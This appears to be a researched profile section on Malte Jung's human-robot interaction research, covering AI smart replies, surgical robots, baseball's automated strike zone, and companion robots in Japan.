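Other results are mixed. Claure and colleagues cite an experiment by Mieczkowski, Jung and others in which smart replies during a collaborative game did not change how people saw each other. In earlier work by Hohenstein and Jung, people whose conversation went badly shifted some of the blame from their partner to the AI. There is more support for the finding that suspected AI use harms how people are perceived. The review *Human 2.0?* finds that people who believe AI helped with a message, especially an emotional one, often see it as less sincere and trust it less. It attributes this mainly to the impression that the sender made no personal effort.

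That explanation matters more now than it did in these experiments, where the smart replies were a few words long and mixed in with messages people typed themselves. Current language models can write a whole apology or condolence note. This saves the sender much more effort, so a reader who suspects AI wrote it has more to resent, and the benefits that Hohenstein and colleagues measured among strangers discussing a work policy may not carry over to such a note between friends.

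## Field studies of robots in use and his views on design

Jung's group also studies machines in places where people already use them, because many of the people in his experiments were strangers who did one task together. Their careers did not depend on the machine, and they had no customs for it to disturb and no power to change its rules. "You're bringing technology into a game that has a culture and a history," Jung said of the camera system in baseball, according to *Cornell study examines MLBs AI strike zone system*.

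Interviews can also lead researchers to a question they did not start with. Wang and colleagues began their study of Major League Baseball's Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) by asking people what they thought of it. In the early interviews, fans praised the system for making "correct" calls, although its strike zone differs from the one in the rulebook. The researchers then made this difference the subject of the study. An experiment would have required them to choose the question beforehand, but it would have let them separate cause from coincidence, which is much harder with interviews and observation.

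### The operating room

Jung and his colleagues spent two years doing fieldwork at two hospitals that used a surgical robot, which a surgeon controls from a distance. In operations without the robot, team members huddle around the patient, close enough to touch one another. With the robot, they were further apart and had to make new efforts to keep track of what the others were doing. They also became less sensitive to each other's feelings.

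In *Sensing (Co)operations*, Cheatle, Pelikan and colleagues (2019) used fieldwork in two teaching hospitals to study how surgeons and their teams adjust when the da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot, changes what they can see and feel.

The surgical robot influences the group's affect by changing where people stand, without speaking, nodding or handing anything out unfairly. An experimenter designing a robot's social behavior would probably not have thought to vary where people stand. But surgeons may use the robot for different operations from the ones they do by hand, so some of the difference between the teams could come from the operation.

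### Baseball's automated strike zone

When a pitcher throws and the batter does not swing, the umpire behind home plate decides whether the ball crossed the strike zone, an invisible area above the plate. If it did, the pitch is a strike; otherwise, it is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

The league began testing ABS in 2019 and adopted it for every regular-season game in 2026. An umpire still calls each pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and the cameras then settle it. A team can keep challenging until it has been wrong twice.

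*Million Eyes on the "Robot Umps"* (Kamino, Wen-Yi and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Jung's group, argued that HRI researchers had neglected sports. Millions of people watch robot umpires at work, and far more people have argued about an umpire's call than have screened job applicants or judged a criminal case. The machines also change who has authority. In South Korea, where the top league automates every ball and strike call, the home-plate umpire mostly announces decisions the machine has made.

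For the main study, Wang and colleagues interviewed seven league executives and 11 fans between March and December 2025. From December 2024 they also reviewed documents and attended games, and Kamino went to two umpire training camps. The listed interviewees include no active umpires or players. The league directed the researchers to its executives, and the researchers found the fans through their own social networks. The study is therefore strongest on how the league designed the system and weaker on what working under it is like. Several executives said that some umpires would prefer full automation because nobody would then scrutinize their every call, but the researchers did not interview umpires to check this.

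The zone that ABS enforces differs from the rulebook's in almost every dimension:

| | Rulebook | ABS | ABS for a 72-inch batter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the pants, in the batting stance | 53.5% of standing height | 38.5 inches |
| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batting stance | 27% of standing height | 19.4 inches |
| Shape | Box over the whole plate | Flat rectangle at the middle of the plate | 17 inches wide, 19.1 inches high |

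A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle. A baseball has a radius of about 1.45 inches, so for this batter the center of the ball can be as low as 18.0 inches or as high as 40.0. If the batter crouches, the rulebook zone moves down but the ABS zone stays where it is.

The league chose height over stance because officials worried about the reliability of the stance data. When the league tested a zone based on stance in 2023, the tracking system had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder.

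The league chose the percentages for business reasons. Fans want to see batters hit the ball, so the league looked for a zone that would reduce both strikeouts and walks. It found that a smaller zone reduced strikeouts but increased walks. The final setting lowered strikeouts slightly in testing.

The league's flat strike zone follows how umpires customarily call pitches. A curveball that drops steeply as it crosses the plate can clip a corner of the rulebook's three-dimensional zone. That makes it a strike under the rules, but umpires usually call it a ball. When the league tested a three-dimensional zone in 2019, players complained about these pitches. Umpires later warned that calling them strikes would infuriate the teams and destroy the system's credibility. The league therefore adopted a flat zone and later moved it from the front of the plate to the middle, where fewer of these curveballs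 touch it.

These choices matter more than the cameras' precision. During testing, the top of the zone ranged from 51% to 56% of a batter's height, a difference of 3.6 inches for a 72-inch batter. League officials put the tracking system's median error at 0.17 inches.

The league also had to decide how often to use the machine. In its 2024 survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% wanted human umpires only and 8% wanted full automation. Among fans, the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%. Challenges leave room for skills such as framing, in which a catcher receives a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. Judging by the survey, the system is closer to a compromise than to the "consensus-building platform" Kamino has called it, because 46% of players and coaches preferred something else.

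Wang and colleagues conclude that the enforcement technology becomes the rule rather than approximating it. They compare it to the umpire in an old joke who says of pitches, "They ain't nothin' until I call 'em." Researchers should therefore ask how people experience such a system as well as how closely it matches the written rule.

This is persuasive for the shape of the zone, since better cameras could not have settled whether a steep curveball should be a strike. It is less persuasive for measurement, because the cameras can still misplace a pitch after the league has set the top of the zone at 53.5%, and people's experience is a poor way to detect such errors. One fan called the system "99% accurate" and cited the animation that plays after each challenge, but the animation would look just as convincing if the measurement were off by half an inch.

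### The first season in numbers

Wang and colleagues finished their fieldwork before ABS reached the regular season. By autumn 2026, players had made 10,557 challenges and won 54% of them, according to the Associated Press article *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Players challenge only calls they doubt, so 54% is not the umpires' overall error rate. Catchers won 59% of their challenges and batters 49%.

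Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, studied how umpires changed, using 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to August 2026. Near each edge of the zone, their basic model is:

probability of a strike call = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

Here d is how far inside the ABS edge a pitch lands, α is how far outside that edge the umpire's own boundary lies, and σ is how gradually the umpire's calls change from ball to strike, all in inches. If α is 0.5 and σ is 1, a pitch exactly on the ABS edge has a 62% chance of being called a strike. If the umpire's boundary moves in to match the ABS edge, α becomes 0 and the chance falls to 50%.

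In 2026, umpires' boundaries moved further towards the ABS zone than the trend of earlier years predicted, at every edge except the top. σ stayed on its trend, so umpires moved their boundary without becoming unusually consistent about it. When the most common type of fastball passed just outside the ABS zone, umpires called it a strike 25% of the time in 2026, compared with an average of 42% from 2015 to 2025.

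This is better evidence than the interviews that the technology becomes the rule. Players challenge only about four calls a game, but umpires seem to have changed how they judge unchallenged pitches. Lee and colleagues cannot say why, because all umpires got the challenge system and the new zone at the same time. The umpires may have feared a public correction or simply learned the new zone.

Single corrections had a shorter effect. After the machine changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game, but Lee and colleagues could not detect the change at the start of their next game. Changing a strike to a ball had no statistically significant effect.

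Many wrong calls also go unchallenged. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged it 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding side 31% to 65%. Players cannot see a pitch's exact location, and a team that fails a challenge has one fewer left. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a batter who accepted a third strike with two runners on base, although public tracking data put the pitch outside the zone.

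Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, analyzed 1.2 million pitches from before and after South Korea's league automated every call in 2024. Framing had been a stable skill, but after automation its effect on calls was indistinguishable from noise. Human umpires had also been 6.7 percentage points less likely to call a borderline strike when the batter already had two strikes, and this leniency disappeared too. Full automation did end framing, as feared, but framing had been worth only a few runs per catcher each season, so if fans miss it, it will mostly be because they enjoyed watching it.

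None of these three studies measures whether players and umpires argue less or think better of each other, the question closest to Jung's earlier work.

### Companion robots in Japan

In *Constructing a Social Life with Robots*, Kamino, Jung and Sabanović (2024) studied what people do with one another around companion robots, rather than the robots' own features. Unlike baseball's cameras, these robots have a body and a personality, which designers often assume make a robot social. Kamino spent months in Tokyo visiting homes, cafés, robot stores and company events. The owners she met had a robot dog (Sony's aibo), a small humanoid (SHARP's RoBoHoN) or a soft, warm robot with animated eyes (Groove X's LOVOT).

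Owners met for coffee with their robots and held birthday parties for them, and the manufacturers sponsored events that brought owners together. Jung told Tech Briefs that a robot's sociality comes from "interactions people have with each other around the machine", and that a cuter or better-programmed character is not enough. Kamino said that owners whom others portray as lonely have many friends, some of whom they met through their robots. But researchers who look for owners at meetups will mostly find sociable ones, because owners who stay at home alone with a robot are much harder to recruit. The study therefore shows that robots can bring people together, but not how often they do.

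In *The Lifecycle of Social Robots* (2024), Kamino, Šabanović and Jung studied what happens when the robots break down. Between May and November 2023, Kamino interviewed 13 owners aged 31 to 76, as well as representatives of SHARP, Groove X and A-FUN, a company that repairs old models of Sony's robot dog. Several owners were stockpiling parts in case the manufacturer stopped supporting their robot. Most owners worried about what would happen to their robot after they died, and three friends had promised to look after each other's robots.

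A-FUN leaves the scratches on a robot's body because owners regard them as proof of a shared life. Some parts are no longer made, so the company takes them from five or six donated robots for each one it restores. Before dismantling the donated robots, it arranges a Buddhist funeral for them, with a name tag around each robot's neck. It does this for 60 to 70 robots a year.

A working robot can cause distress as well. One man inherited his mother's aibo. It mistook him for her because they looked alike, and it kept coming to him every day. He and his wife found this hard to watch, so they erased its memory.

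Kamino and colleagues recommend that designers make robots easy to fix and give owners a fitting way to part with them. They also cite the robot ethicist Kate Darling, who asks whether it is exploitative to charge people for the cloud services that keep a beloved robot running. Their findings add to this concern, because a company that encourages owners to see its product as a living thing can charge a great deal to keep it "alive". Some of A-FUN's repairs cost as much as $700. Some owners were glad that companies treated their robots as living things, so the practice can comfort people and also take advantage of them.

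### What counts as a robot, and which ones to build

Generalizing from such cases, Jung argued in a session hosted by IDEO on April 21, 2026, that a robot includes its hardware, the people who maintain it, the rules that govern it and the expectations around it. His model was the Zimbabwe bush pump, a hand-operated water pump that depends on the community that installs and maintains it. On this view, ABS includes the two-challenge limit as well as the cameras, and an old aibo includes A-FUN and its donors.

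This view helps designers, because changing a rule may improve a system more than changing a machine. But if a robot includes everyone around it, it is harder to say what the machine itself caused or who is responsible when something goes wrong. An engineer who moves the strike zone and a player who wastes a challenge both affect the result, but they do not have the same responsibility for it.

Jung also said that before asking how to build robots, designers should ask which robots ought to exist, and why. IDEO's summary gives no test for deciding this, but it describes how his team explores the question. At Cornell's Statler Hotel, the team tries out robotic laundry and luggage carts, starting with cardboard prototypes and Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person operates the robot. A cardboard cart is easy to abandon, so the team can find out that a robot is a bad idea before anyone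 has invested in it. But the operator may steer around a hurried guest better than software could, so a cart that works well in such a trial could still fail once software controls it.

### Machines as teammates

Jung argued against humanlike machine "teammates" in a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany on August 11, 2025. In his view, his experiments with unequal turns and AI-suggested replies show that machines can improve short-term productivity and make conversations more positive but can also damage relationships within a team. Designers who focus on making a machine a good teammate may overlook how it affects the people on the team.

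Other researchers defend the comparison with a teammate on practical grounds. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues argued that people and machines working together need to be able to predict each other's actions. They also argued that people should be able to redirect the machine, and that the machine should make its status and intentions clear. A machine can do its own part well and still leave people worse off if it gives no warning of what it will do next.

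Humanlike design may also have benefits. In the 2025 position paper on baseball, Jung and his co-authors suggest that it might help people who distrust machines accept a robot referee's decisions, though they also warn against too much trust. In the experiment by Traeger and colleagues, a robot that admitted mistakes and told jokes got people to talk to each other more.

Jung proposes judging a machine by its effect on the relationships among people. This is a good criterion, but it does not rule out designing machines as teammates. His experiments did not compare a machine designed as a teammate with the same machine designed as a tool, so they cannot show that the teammate design causes the harm. The robot arm in the tower experiment had no humanlike features, but partners were still less satisfied with each other when it gave out blocks unequally. A machine also doesn't need a face or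 a personality to meet Klein and colleagues' requirements, and a robot arm that signaled who would get the next block would meet one of them. Jung's objection is therefore stronger against humanlike design than against designing machines for teamwork.

### AI risk and regulation

The dangers Jung described in the two talks are social, such as unfair treatment and weaker relationships at work. Neither the abstract of the 2025 talk nor IDEO's summary of the 2026 session mentions catastrophic risk from AI or proposes regulation. He comes closest to a position on policy in the baseball paper, where he and his co-authors contrast the league's seven years of testing with the much faster introduction of AI in schools. They argue that systems in high-stakes settings need at least as much evaluation as the league gave the strike zone, including study of how people experience them.
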